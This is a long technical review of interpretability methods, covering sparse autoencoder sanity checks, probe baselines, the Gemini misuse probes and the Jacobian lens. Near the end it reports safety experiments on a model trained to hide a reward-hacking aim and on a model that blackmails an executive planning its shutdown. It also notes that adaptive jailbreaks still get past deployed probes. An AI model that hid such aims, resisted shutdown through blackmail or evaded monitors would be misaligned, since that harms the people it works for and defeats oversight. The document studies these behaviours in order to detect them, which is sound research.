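In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a trained language model but restricted the autoencoder's training. In one version, they froze the decoder directions at their random starting values. In another, they froze the encoder weights at theirs, so training could change only the thresholds and the decoder. In a "soft-frozen" version, each decoder direction could move as long as its cosine similarity with its starting direction stayed at 0.8 or more.

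On Gemma-2-2B, the soft-frozen version came close to the fully trained one. With BatchTopK, its average label score was 0.88, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained version. On RAVEL, which tests whether one fact can be edited without disturbing others, the soft-frozen version scored up to 0.78 and the fully trained version scored 0.72 to 0.74.

But 0.8 is a loose limit. A direction can keep a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point and still reach 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that starting point, so it can still learn a lot. The strictly frozen versions did worse. With JumpReLU they explained 58% and 60% of the variance, compared with 85% after full training, and with BatchTopK they scored roughly 0.6 on RAVEL. Only about 30% of the features with a frozen encoder had label scores above 0.7.

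The strict versions came closest to full training on classifiers built from the best single feature. These classifiers reached 70% accuracy with frozen decoder directions, the same as with full training, and 65% with a frozen encoder. Korznikov and colleagues point out that among tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by chance.

They also tested autoencoders on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features. When some features were much more common than others, all four designs explained 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the true features, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has learned the true features.

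### Arbitrary labels for probes

Researchers who use probes faced a similar problem earlier. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed the control task, in which a second probe learns a random label for each word. They compare the two probes by *selectivity*:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

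According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), when a probe has low selectivity, researchers can't tell whether it relied on the property they care about.

Activations usually reveal which word is present, which undermines the control task's assumption that they contain no information about the random labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a prompt-based probe that reached 74% accuracy on the control task. This would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but another test in the paper suggested the opposite.

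Control labels can also test for a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether inserting a hidden state from a model's written reasoning into another run will succeed. Early states succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. For example, if there are equal numbers of early and late states, and 80% of the early ones and 20% of the late ones succeed, position alone gives an AUROC of 0.80.

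One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the labels only among states at the same position. In this example, a control probe could still reach 0.80 from position alone, so a real probe that used only position would have zero selectivity. All 50 of the paper's main probes had positive selectivity, with averages of 0.28 in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

### Significance tests against random networks

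*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond, because it didn't correct for testing many locations at once.

The paper proposes running an interpretability method on $B$ null models, such as copies with random weights, and counting how many score at least as well as the real model:

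$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of null models that score at least as well}}{B + 1}$$

If none of 20 null models matches the real one, $p$ is 1/21, or 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

In one experiment, probes predicted the sentiment of film reviews from BERT's activations. They did much better than guessing at every layer, but at no layer were their results statistically distinguishable from those for 100 copies of BERT with random weights. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the random copies. This comparison measures what training added, so the other layers may still contain part-of-speech information, much of which is already available from the tokens and survives random layers.

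A third experiment used Pythia-160M to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The token embeddings explained about 45% of the variance on their own and about 38% after passing through random layers. The trained model's final layers did significantly better than the random ones, which suggests that the model had learned something about geography beyond what its embeddings contain.

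The right null model depends on the claim being tested. Randomly rotating the residual stream, another option in the paper, scrambles its individual entries, so it suits a claim that single entries have meanings. It would be useless for testing an ordinary linear probe, because rotating the probe's weights to match would give the same performance.

*Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations of AI, lists 15 earlier papers with significance checks, some of which compare extracted concepts with randomly sampled ones. Large searches also need a correction for the number of tests. Someone who tested all 1,152 heads of Qwen3-8B separately at the 5% level would expect about 58 to pass by chance. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) suggests that statisticians develop multiple-testing methods for such searches.

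### Minimal controls for three kinds of summary

A control for a selected statistic has to repeat the selection. To test the seven attention statistics, a researcher could shuffle the hallucination labels among answers of the same length, then choose the heads and statistics again. Answer length would still predict the labels as well as before, so length alone could not explain a better result on the real labels. Twenty shuffles would be enough for a basic test. Running the same procedure on a Qwen3 model with random weights would show how much of the signal comes from the text and how much from what Qwen3 learned.

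An axis should be compared with other directions. For a persona vector, a researcher could randomly shuffle the "evil" and "harmless" responses between the two groups, subtract the averages as before, and scale the result to the length of the real vector. The researcher could also include random directions weighted toward those along which activations vary most, since changes there may affect the output more. The researcher would then steer the model with each direction at the same strength and compare the trait scores.

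In *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), removing the direction under study changed the model's generated text in 12 test cases, while removing null directions changed it in 7 to 21, depending on the type of null and the random seed. The generated text therefore gave no evidence of an effect specific to that direction. According to the paper, this doesn't show that the directions are equivalent, because the intervention was usually too weak to change the text at all.

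A minimal control for a dictionary is to train the same autoencoder on a copy of the model with random layers and the original embeddings, then compare label scores among features with similar token entropy, so that single-token features can't hide a difference. Training an autoencoder with a frozen decoder on the real model would show how much the learned directions add. Repeating the control 20 times is rarely practical, since Heap and colleagues needed about 70 hours on one GPU for each version of Pythia-6.9B. With only one control dictionary, the smallest possible $p$ is 0.5, so it makes more sense to report the size of the gap than to claim statistical significance.

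## Sparse features compared with simple probes on practical tasks

A dictionary can beat every random baseline and still perform a task worse than a simpler method. For detecting a known concept, the obvious alternative is a linear probe on the raw activations. A probe needs labeled examples but very little computing, whereas researchers may train a dictionary for one layer on hundreds of millions of tokens.

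### DeepMind's test on harmful requests

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, looked for a task on which sparse features should have an advantage. They chose detecting harmful user requests, and tested on requests that differed from those used in training. A probe with thousands of weights can pick up accidental differences between the harmful and harmless training examples. The team expected a classifier that used only a few meaningful features to be less likely to do so.

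The harmful training requests came from HarmBench, a safety benchmark, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. To make the task harder, the researchers added jailbreaks to some harmful requests and turned some into harmless lookalikes, for example by asking only how many words the harmful text contains. The shifted test set used different source data, jailbreaks and lookalikes, such as a request to repeat the harmful text in capitals. The training set had 4,046 examples, the validation set 1,014 and the shifted test set 3,850.

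All the classifiers used activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. The linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and 0.999 on the shifted data. Classifiers that used a single sparse feature couldn't fit the training examples. Those that used about 20 features fit them and did well on new examples of the same kind, but they were distinctly worse than the probe on the shifted data, where the team had predicted they would be better.

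The dictionaries may have done worse than the probe because they had not been trained on the model's own chat replies. Further training on chat data closed only about half the gap.

The researchers also trained linear probes on the vectors that the autoencoder rebuilt. These scored only 0.002 lower than a probe on the original activations for ordinary test examples, but 0.048 lower for the shifted ones. If these are differences in AUROC, like the other scores, the chance of ranking a harmless request above a harmful one rose from about 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 20 on the shifted examples. So the autoencoder had lost some of the relevant information, and the sparse classifiers' use of too few features wasn't the only problem.

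After this project the team gave fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority and turned to other topics, such as comparing related models and studying models that researchers have deliberately made deceptive. Smith and colleagues say their own result would not have justified the change by itself, but other groups had also reported failures, and clear successes were rare. They still expected the method to be useful for some purposes. Two team members, McDougall and Conmy, later worked on the Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries.

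### Fitting the label or fitting the activation

Training fits a probe to predict a label, whereas it fits a dictionary to reconstruct the activation, without any information about which differences will matter later. Suppose an activation consists of three independent numbers that represent topic, writing style and harmful intent, with variances of 9, 4 and 0.1. A dictionary with room for only two of them minimizes its error by leaving out intent. It still explains 99% of the variance, but it is useless for detecting harm. A probe can ignore topic and style and read the number for intent.

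Real dictionaries have room for thousands of features but can still miss most of the true ones, as Korznikov and colleagues found with artificial activations.

Splitting can also make a classifier miss kinds of harm that were absent from its training data. Suppose that requests about weapons have the activation (1, 0, 0, 1), requests about hacking (0, 1, 0, 1), requests about poison (0, 0, 1, 1), and harmless requests (0, 0, 0, 0). The last number is 1 for every harmful request. A dictionary with one feature for each kind of harm reconstructs these activations perfectly. But if a sparse classifier is trained on these features without any requests about poison, it learns to use only the weapons and hacking features, and it gives requests about poison the same score as harmless ones.

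The difference of means between the harmful and harmless training examples is (0.5, 0.5, 0, 1). Weapons and hacking requests project to 1.5 on this direction, poison requests to 1, and harmless requests to 0. The direction works on poison requests, which were absent from training, because it includes the part shared by all the harmful requests.

This would explain why sparse classifiers did well until the data shifted, but Smith and colleagues couldn't establish the cause. Alternatively, the model may have no single concept of harmful intent, in which case even a perfect dictionary might not contain a feature for it. The researchers also became less sure that an ideal autoencoder should beat a probe on shifted data.

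### Scarce, unbalanced and wrong labels

A single task could be a bad fit for sparse features. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested 113 datasets, with questions as different as whether a headline made the front page and whether one sentence implies another. For each dataset, they selected the 16 or 128 features whose average values differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic regression on them. They compared this with five standard classifiers trained on the raw activations of Gemma-2-9B.

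With so many methods and datasets, sparse features are bound to score best on some datasets by luck. The researchers therefore used validation data to choose a method for each dataset, then measured its score on the test data. They did this once with sparse features among the options and once without. With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, sparse features scored best on the validation data for 14 of the 113 datasets, but including them slightly lowered the average test score.

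They then made the conditions harder, since that is where a small set of meaningful features should help most:

- They cut the training data to as few as two examples.
- They varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%.
- They flipped up to half of the training labels at random.

Sparse features had no meaningful average advantage in any of these conditions. For the flipped labels, the validation data were corrupted too, so the researchers compared one sparse classifier directly with logistic regression.

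Sparse features also tended to do worse on eight datasets with shifted test data. In one task, detecting the phrase "living room", a single feature had an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 after they were translated into French. The feature fired most strongly on the English phrase and not at all on the French one, although its label, "mentions of living rooms", suggests it would fire on both.

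Anthropic researchers had earlier reported a slight advantage for sparse features in detecting biology-related misuse. They used each feature's highest value anywhere in the text, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues had used only its value at the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried the highest value too, the share of datasets on which sparse features won rose from 2% to 20%, but the competing probes still used only the last token. After Kantamneni's team added a probe that could use every token, the share fell to 9%. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they say this happened repeatedly, with early results looking promising until they found a stronger baseline.

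### AxBench adds steering

Researchers want to use features to steer a model as well as to detect concepts. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested both uses on two Gemma 2 models, at two layers of each. For each layer, they took 500 concepts from the published labels of sparse features and had a language model write examples of each concept.

To score steering, a judge model rated each reply from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, followed the user's instruction and was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three. Ratings of 2, 1 and 1 give 1.2, while a perfect reply that never mentions the concept gets 0. These are the averages over the four layers:

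| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Sparse feature, chosen with labeled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |
| Sparse feature, chosen by its published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |

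ReFT-r1, the researchers' own method, trains one direction for both jobs at once. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training small additions to its weights.

Sparse features scored only 0.695, mostly because of their labels. When Wu and colleagues ignored the published labels and used training examples to pick the best feature for each concept, the score rose to 0.917, closing about 90% of the gap to the best method, which scored 0.942. Counting words works almost as well, so the detection test mostly measures vocabulary recognition. The remaining difference is therefore weak evidence about which method better captures an abstract concept.

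Choosing features with labeled examples didn't improve steering, though. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that better labels for the features can. They compared features with the tags users had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. If a feature fired often in posts tagged "baseball" and seldom in others, they labeled it "baseball" and steered with it. On several of the sites, their features steered Gemma-2-9B about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but not as well as prompting.

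The comparison is inexact because Jørgensen and Hansen used different layers and simpler concepts, on which prompting also scored higher than before. They also kept only the 50 best matches between features and tags, from a dictionary of about 131,000 features. So some sparse features do steer well once somebody has worked out what they represent, but the dictionary may not contain a good feature for the particular concept someone needs to steer.

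### The best detector may steer badly

On AxBench, the linear probe ranks near the top for detection but near the bottom for steering. To see how this can happen, suppose harmless requests have activations $(n, n)$ and harmful ones have $(1+n, n)$, where $n$ is noise that varies from request to request. Subtracting the second number from the first removes the noise, so a probe along $(1, -1)$ separates the two kinds of request perfectly. But the average harmful request differs from the average harmless one only in the first number. Steering along the probe's direction would also lower the second number, which has nothing to do with harm.

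How much this matters depends on what the later layers use. A gradient measures that more directly, because it shows how a small change inside the model would change its error in predicting a particular word. *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection* (Drechsel and Herbold, 2026) compares directions built from activations with directions built from gradients, using pairs such as "he" and "she" in the same sentence. Across 15 tasks and ten models, averaged differences between activations were best for detection, and gradients were best for changing the model's behaviour. Using gradients for the activations, without changing the model's weights, kept most of the improvement in intervention.

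The best direction for detection is therefore usually not the best for intervention. Persona vectors are averaged differences between activations, so they may well be better suited to monitoring a trait than to controlling it. Results for ReFT-r1 suggest that a single direction can work reasonably well for both if researchers train it to, but prompting still beat ReFT-r1 at steering by a wide margin.

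### Finding what nobody labeled

A probe needs a label, so someone has to think of the concept first. Sparse features can reveal concepts that nobody thought to label. While preparing an experiment, Smith and colleagues looked at which features best separated HarmBench from Alpaca, and one of the best seemed to respond to question marks. Only Alpaca contained questions, while every harmful example was an instruction, so a classifier could have scored well without detecting any harm.

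The team removed this and other formatting differences before comparing the methods. That probably also helped the linear probe, which might otherwise have learned to rely on question marks and done worse on the shifted data. The comparison therefore understates how useful the dictionary was to the project as a whole.

Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar flaw in a dataset of texts by people and by ChatGPT. A feature that fired mainly on full stops distinguished the two with an AUROC of 0.82, because the AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. But they also found the flaw without a dictionary, by running an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text and seeing that it responded most strongly to punctuation.

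Another feature exposed errors in CoLA, a standard set of sentences labeled as grammatical or ungrammatical. Many sentences where the feature did not match the label were in fact ungrammatical. Three language models then judged 1,000 of the sentences, and their majority vote differed from 25% of the labels. Here too, logistic regression on the raw activations could find the mislabeled sentences.

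On the sentences with disputed labels, the single feature was considerably more accurate than logistic regression. The two were about equally accurate overall, so the feature must have done worse on the other sentences. Its advantage on the disputed sentences may come simply from having learned less from the wrong labels.

The dictionary still saves work, because it offers many separate features with ready-made descriptions, while a probe mixes everything that predicts the label into one direction. Like the discovery about short, unhelpful answers in a preference dataset, these examples each revealed a problem in the data. They are weaker evidence that sparse features can reveal an unexpected goal or plan inside a model. Smith and colleagues point out that, since the problem is in the data, researchers can look for it with one model's dictionary before they train a different model.

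### HalluSAE and its baselines

Better dictionaries might eventually catch up with probes at detection. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs published in 2023 and 2024 and found a slight upward trend that wasn't statistically significant. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* warns that reconstruction error may be a poor guide to performance on practical tasks, as the SAEBench results also suggested.

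Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *HalluSAE*, changed the way they select features instead. Their method detects hallucinations in Gemma-2-9B with existing Gemma Scope dictionaries. It first looks for the layers where the features of hallucinated answers move away from the average for correct answers, which are layers 23 to 35. It then estimates how much each feature favours the wrong answer over the right one:

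$$C_i = s_i \, d_i \cdot (u_{\text{wrong}} - u_{\text{correct}})$$

Here $s_i$ is the feature's value, $d_i$ is its direction, and the two $u$ vectors are the columns of the unembedding matrix for the wrong and right tokens. If a feature has the value 4 and the dot product is 0.5, the feature directly adds 2 to the wrong token's lead. The method keeps the 100 features with the largest average effect and trains a logistic regression on them.

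This classifier had an AUROC of 0.929 on HaluEval, compared with 0.844 for the best alternative, HaloScope. On TriviaQA questions, which weren't used for training, the classifier scored 0.804 and HaloScope scored 0.789. Some of the features are easy to describe. For example, one is most active when the model wrongly gives the year 1993.

The baselines are too weak to show that sparse features caused the improvement. The linear probe uses only layer 35. HaloScope, as the researchers set it up, uses six layers and a neural network with 21,504 inputs and about 11 million weights. That network was trained on only 1,260 examples, so it could easily overfit. The evaluation lacks a comparison with a well-regularized linear probe on the same 13 layers as the sparse-feature method.

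The researchers appear to have chosen the layers using all 1,800 HaluEval examples, including the test set. On TriviaQA, the lead is only 1.5 points, with a sampling error of about 0.7 points on each score, and an appendix gives 0.840 instead of 0.804 for what seems to be the same result. The researchers did balance HaluEval for length, so word counts, which could separate the original correct and hallucinated answers, shouldn't explain the result on that dataset. I think HalluSAE is a promising way to select readable features, but it doesn't yet show that they detect hallucinations better than a good probe.

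### Probes inside Gemini

Smith and colleagues expected probes to be useful for monitoring that takes little compute, and Google now uses them that way. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) developed probes that flag requests for help with cyberattacks and tested them on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their findings informed the probes Google has deployed in public versions of Gemini. Four of these researchers also worked on the 2025 test.

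Probes are attractive mainly because they cost little to run. Having a second language model check every request may double the cost of running the service, whereas a probe adds almost nothing because it uses activations the model has already computed. The best probes had error rates comparable to those of language-model classifiers at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

The two can be combined so that the probe classifies the clear cases and a language model handles the uncertain ones. When the probe passed on 8% of requests, the combination made fewer errors than either method alone, although the error bars were wide. A combination that cost about a fiftieth as much as Gemini 2.5 Flash also did better than Flash alone.

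The hardest technical problem was long inputs. A simple probe averages its score over all tokens, which works when the harmful part makes up much of the request. If ten harmful tokens score 5 each and all other tokens score −1, the average is 2 in a request of 20 tokens. In a request of 10,000 tokens, it is −0.99, almost the same as the −1 it would be without the harmful part.

Training on long inputs would help, but Kramár and colleagues changed the probe instead, which they found gave similar results at less than a tenth of the cost. One version takes the highest score of any token. Another averages the scores in every window of ten tokens and takes the highest average. In the example, both give 5, however long the request is. Averaging also gives some protection against false alarms, because a single token with a score of 5 among tokens at −1 would raise the average only to −0.4.

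These probes first pass each activation through a small neural network, and some combine ten separate scores, so they are harder to interpret than a simple linear direction such as a persona vector. New jailbreaks and conversations with several turns remain difficult for them, and the improvements did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who keep adapting their prompts to get past the probe.

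## The Jacobian lens, which reads a layer as words it may lead to

Lens methods turn an activation into a ranked list of words, much as the model turns its final layer into a ranked list of possible next tokens. Because they use the model's own vocabulary as labels, they don't need the labeled examples required to train a probe, or the descriptions that sparse features need after training.

### The logit lens

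The earliest version, the logit lens, applies the model's unembedding matrix directly to the residual stream at an intermediate layer, skipping the layers that remain. The model itself uses this matrix only after its last layer. The shortcut works reasonably well near the end of the model, because the remaining layers add little to the residual stream.

The logit lens usually fails in early layers, because the model may store a word there along a different direction from the one the unembedding reads. Suppose the stream has only two numbers, and the unembedding reads "spider" from the first and "red" from the second. If an early layer stores "spider" in the second number and later layers move it to the first, the early activation (0.2, 3) stands for "spider". The logit lens would score "red" at 3 and "spider" at 0.2.

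A later method, the tuned lens, trains a linear map for each layer so that the readout matches the model's final prediction. It tends to skip the intermediate steps. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), of Anthropic, compared lenses in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, numbering layers from 0 to 100 by depth. In one of their prompts, the model had to identify Mars before it could answer "red". The tuned lens ranked "red" first from layer 38 onwards. The logit lens gave only fragments such as "vah" and "valea" below layer 58, but showed "Mars" and then "red" in later layers.

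### From a derivative to a list of words

The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in the same paper, measures how later layers respond to a small change in the activation. For each number in a token's stream at layer $\ell$, the researchers calculate how much a tiny increase would change every number in the final layer's stream, both at that token and at every later one. These derivatives form a table called a Jacobian matrix. The researchers average it over all the token positions and over 1,000 ordinary texts of 128 tokens each:

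$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\,t' \ge t,\,\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the stream at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average. The result is one fixed matrix per layer, which the researchers then use to read any activation:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell))$$

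$W_U$ is the unembedding matrix, and "norm" is the rescaling the model normally applies just before $W_U$. In the two-number example, $J_\ell$ would swap the numbers, turning (0.2, 3) into (3, 0.2), so "spider" would come first. Leaving out $J_\ell$ gives the logit lens. Each row of $W_U J_\ell$ is a direction for one vocabulary entry. In the example, the direction for "spider" at the early layer is (0, 1).

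The averaging separates a word from the uses a particular prompt makes of it. Suppose the researchers slightly strengthen one direction in ten prompts, with these invented effects on the scores of three words:

| Prompt | "spider" | "eight" | "silk" |
|---|---|---|---|
| One about legs | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| One about webs | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Eight others | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The prompt about legs would suggest that the direction means "eight", but the average correctly points to "spider".

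Including later tokens in the average also matters. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) collects responses to the paper from outside researchers invited by Anthropic. In it, Neel Nanda describes a model that reads "Michael Jordan" and immediately retrieves "basketball", although that is unlikely to be the next word. He notes that versions of the lens restricted to the current token do only slightly better than the logit lens on the paper's tests.

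### A sum in three steps

Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", which it answered correctly with 49. They applied the lens at the last token and tracked the ranks of 21, 42 and 49 through the layers. None of the three ranked highly in the first third of the model. Around layer 71 their ranks diverged, and 21 reached first place. About eight layers later 42 reached first place, and 49 did so only in the final layers. A person would work out the sum in the same order, and neither 21 nor 42 appears in the prompt or the answer.

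Nanda found this result particularly convincing, partly because the researchers also located the same bands of layers without the lens, using directions built from averaged activations. He cautioned that they sampled only some layers, so the boundaries may be less sharp than they look.

### How much of a layer the words cover

The vocabulary has more entries than the stream has dimensions, so a sum of enough word directions could rebuild any activation exactly. To find the part of an activation that words describe well, the researchers look for the combination of at most about 25 word directions, all with positive weights, that comes closest to the activation. They call the set of all such combinations the J-space, and the closest match is the activation's J-space component.

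In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model behind most of the results, about 25 directions typically improved the match more than random directions did. Together they explained at most 10% of the variance in the activations beyond what random directions explained. The lens produced meaningful words only between about layers 38 and 92. Earlier readouts were mostly noise, and later ones gave the next token. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether the early layers contain nothing the model could put into words or whether the lens fails to read what is there.

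The 25 words on the list also represent fewer than 25 ideas. For example, after the model had read just "shark", the list included "whale", "fish" and "ocean". When the model read long sequences of unrelated words, only about six of them were present at any point across all the middle layers combined, and only one or two in any single layer.

The paper compares the J-space to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists use to explain conscious access, but takes no position on whether language models have experiences.

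### Naming a sport and thinking of oranges

In the first experiments, the researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Just before the answer, "Soccer" ranked high in the lens. They then measured how much of the "Soccer" and "Rugby" directions the activation contained and swapped the two amounts, leaving the rest of the activation unchanged. If the amounts were 5 and 1, they became 1 and 5. After this change, the model answered "Rugby".

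This is nearly circular, because the lens selects directions by their effect on output words. For a better test, the researchers built a vector for each concept without the lens. They asked the model to describe the concept, took the activation just before its reply, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They then split this vector into a J-space component, which held only 6–7% of its variance, and a remainder. Swapping the J-space components put the new word among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainders and 88% for the lens's own directions.

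Before this test, the researchers scaled both parts to the same length. The remainder is nearly four times as long in the original vector, so the percentages compare the parts' effects at equal length, not their natural contributions. The result is more convincing because, in a follow-up, swapping the remainders had no effect when the researchers held the relevant word directions at their original values, which kept the concept from re-entering the J-space.

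They also tested whether the model could hold a concept in mind while doing something else. When they told it to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, "orange" was the lens's top word in several layers midway through the copied sentence. When they told it to work out 3² − 2 while copying, "nine" appeared, followed by "seven" in later layers. Without such instructions, the target words almost never appeared.

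But this is weaker evidence of deliberate control than it seems, because mentioning the target in the prompt, with no instruction to think about it, was nearly as effective. Telling the model not to think about the target left it in the lens about as often as mentioning it did. Only describing the target as irrelevant to the task made it appear less often.

### Swapping a spider for an ant

The most important experiments concern words that the model uses to reach an answer but never writes. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers. Replacing "spider" with "ant" in those layers changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such two-step questions, the swap produced the intended new answer in 54% of trials with the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

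Swapping the animals took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the numbers, which suggests that later layers compute the number from the animal. If the animal swap worked only because the "spider" direction overlaps with the one for "8", and "ant" with "6", then exchanging the animals would also exchange some of the answers, and both swaps should take effect at the same depth.

The researchers again tested whether the J-space matters more than the rest of the activation. They built a direction for each hidden concept from prompts that imply it in different ways. The direction's J-space component, which accounts for roughly 10–15% of the variance, changed the answer as intended in 61% of 90 questions. The rest of the direction did so in 28%, and in only 6% when the researchers kept the concept's word directions fixed.

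One swap can also affect several kinds of answer. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. But across 16 question types about countries, months, animals and numbers, swaps worked in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when their strength was doubled. Most failures involved concepts that were already weak in the lens, especially small numbers. Either the model handles those concepts outside the J-space, or it represents them along directions the lens doesn't capture.

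### What the model can do without it

To find out which abilities depend on the J-space, the researchers removed the ten most active word directions at every token over a band of layers. They kept any word that was among the ten most likely next tokens, to avoid deleting the answer. With the widest band, Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on the two-step questions fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero.

Its scores barely changed on multiple-choice knowledge questions, finding answers in a passage, classifying sentiment, judging grammar and picking the odd one out. It scored well below an intact Haiku 4.5 on analogies, translation, summaries, sonnets, simple ciphers and general-knowledge questions without answer options. Its scores on maths problems dropped much less when it could write out its working.

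The researchers removed ten directions, although about 25 are typically active, and the model got much worse at general-knowledge questions when it had to produce the answers itself. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), therefore goes too far when it describes this as deleting the J-space entirely and lists recalling simple facts among the abilities that don't involve it.

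The tasks that survived also all require the model to choose from a few options or copy from a text, whereas in most of the damaged tasks it has to come up with words. Some of the damage may therefore come from disrupting directions tied to words rather than from a loss of reasoning. The maths results suggest that this isn't the whole explanation, because writing out the working requires more words but made the model less vulnerable.

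### When a listed word is unused, and a used fact is unlisted

A word on the lens's list may play no part in what the model is doing at that moment. In one experiment, the researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the model's activations. The model then called the passage French, and when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish, although "Spanish" had appeared in the lens for all of these tasks.

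The lens can also miss information that the model is using. When the model continued a text with lines of fixed width, it broke the lines in roughly the right places, which requires keeping track of their length. But numbers appeared in the lens only when the researchers asked for the length or for something that depended on it, such as the first letter of the number.

### Labels without an interpreter

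Unlike a sparse autoencoder, the lens needs no training, and nobody has to write labels for its directions. It also has no random starting weights, so the same prompts always give the same matrix. Even with ten prompts, it was better than the logit and tuned lenses at finding known intermediate concepts, and more prompts helped only a little. But these results are overall scores, which don't measure whether each word's direction stays the same when the prompts change.

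Someone still has to interpret the list. The lens ranks words for any activation, even a meaningless one, and Gurnee and colleagues say that they sometimes can't make sense of the top words. They haven't measured how often this happens. A list with "spider", "legs" and "eight" also doesn't show how the three are related. Methods that describe an activation in sentences can express such relations, but they require more computation and their descriptions may include made-up details.

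Concepts without their own token are harder to find. "Blackmail" appears only as "black", and "photosynthesis" as "phot". The researchers therefore built a "template lens" for about 12,700 common words, using the average activation just before each word would appear. It finds words of one to four tokens about equally well, but, like the tuned lens, it sometimes skips the intermediate steps and shows only the answer.

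The choice of vocabulary also affects claims about the J-space as a whole. In another invited commentary, Patrick Butlin and three colleagues point out that "Dog", "DOG" and the French "chien" may each have a separate token, while "sheepdog" may have none, so the number of active words is a poor measure of how many concepts are active. They also question one sign that the J-space is a shared hub, the unusually strong response of later parts of the network to its directions. The lens picks directions that affect future output, so they would probably be influential even if they had little else in common. Butlin and his colleagues accept that the model has a special set of accessible representations, but they aren't yet convinced that these form one unified system.

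In safety work, the lens may be most useful for suggesting what to investigate. The researchers applied it to a model that others had trained to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scores its answers, and to hide this aim. The lens's top 25 words included "reward" and "bias" even for unrelated questions such as "What is 17 times 23?". Neither word appeared when they applied the lens to a normally trained model, or when they applied the logit lens to the deceptive one. Nanda was impressed but warns that such training may make a model represent its narrow training topic all the time, which would make the aim unusually easy to find.

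Nanda is more sceptical of a test in which Sonnet 4.5 discovers that an executive plans to shut it down, and the model has the chance to blackmail him. After the researchers removed directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional", the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, compared with none before. The share of runs in which it wrote that the situation was a test fell from 71% to 3%. Nanda suggests that the intervention may simply have stopped the model from writing such words, which would have affected the rest of its reasoning.

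### Partial replications in Qwen

Nanda and two junior researchers, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, repeated some of the experiments on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, using 25 prompts to build the lens. The results were mixed:

| Experiment | Result in Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Intermediate words in multilingual prompts | Replicated, for both reading and swapping |
| Intended words behind typing errors | Replicated |
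| Holding a concept while copying text | Moderate success |
| Changing a reported word | Weak effect in the expected direction |
| Two-step factual questions | Swapping the final answer worked better than swapping the hidden step |
| Planned rhymes and arithmetic | Failed |

The result for two-step questions matters most because it leaves open an explanation that the timing test had ruled out in Claude, namely that swapping "France" for "China" shifts the answer directly, without a second step of reasoning. This could happen if the direction for "Paris" is roughly the direction for "France" plus one for "capital city". Nanda thinks his questions were too easy and that the failures may be due to experimental mistakes or a weaker model. He still believes that models keep intermediate results in a kind of working memory, and that the lens gives a rough view of it, with false positives and gaps.

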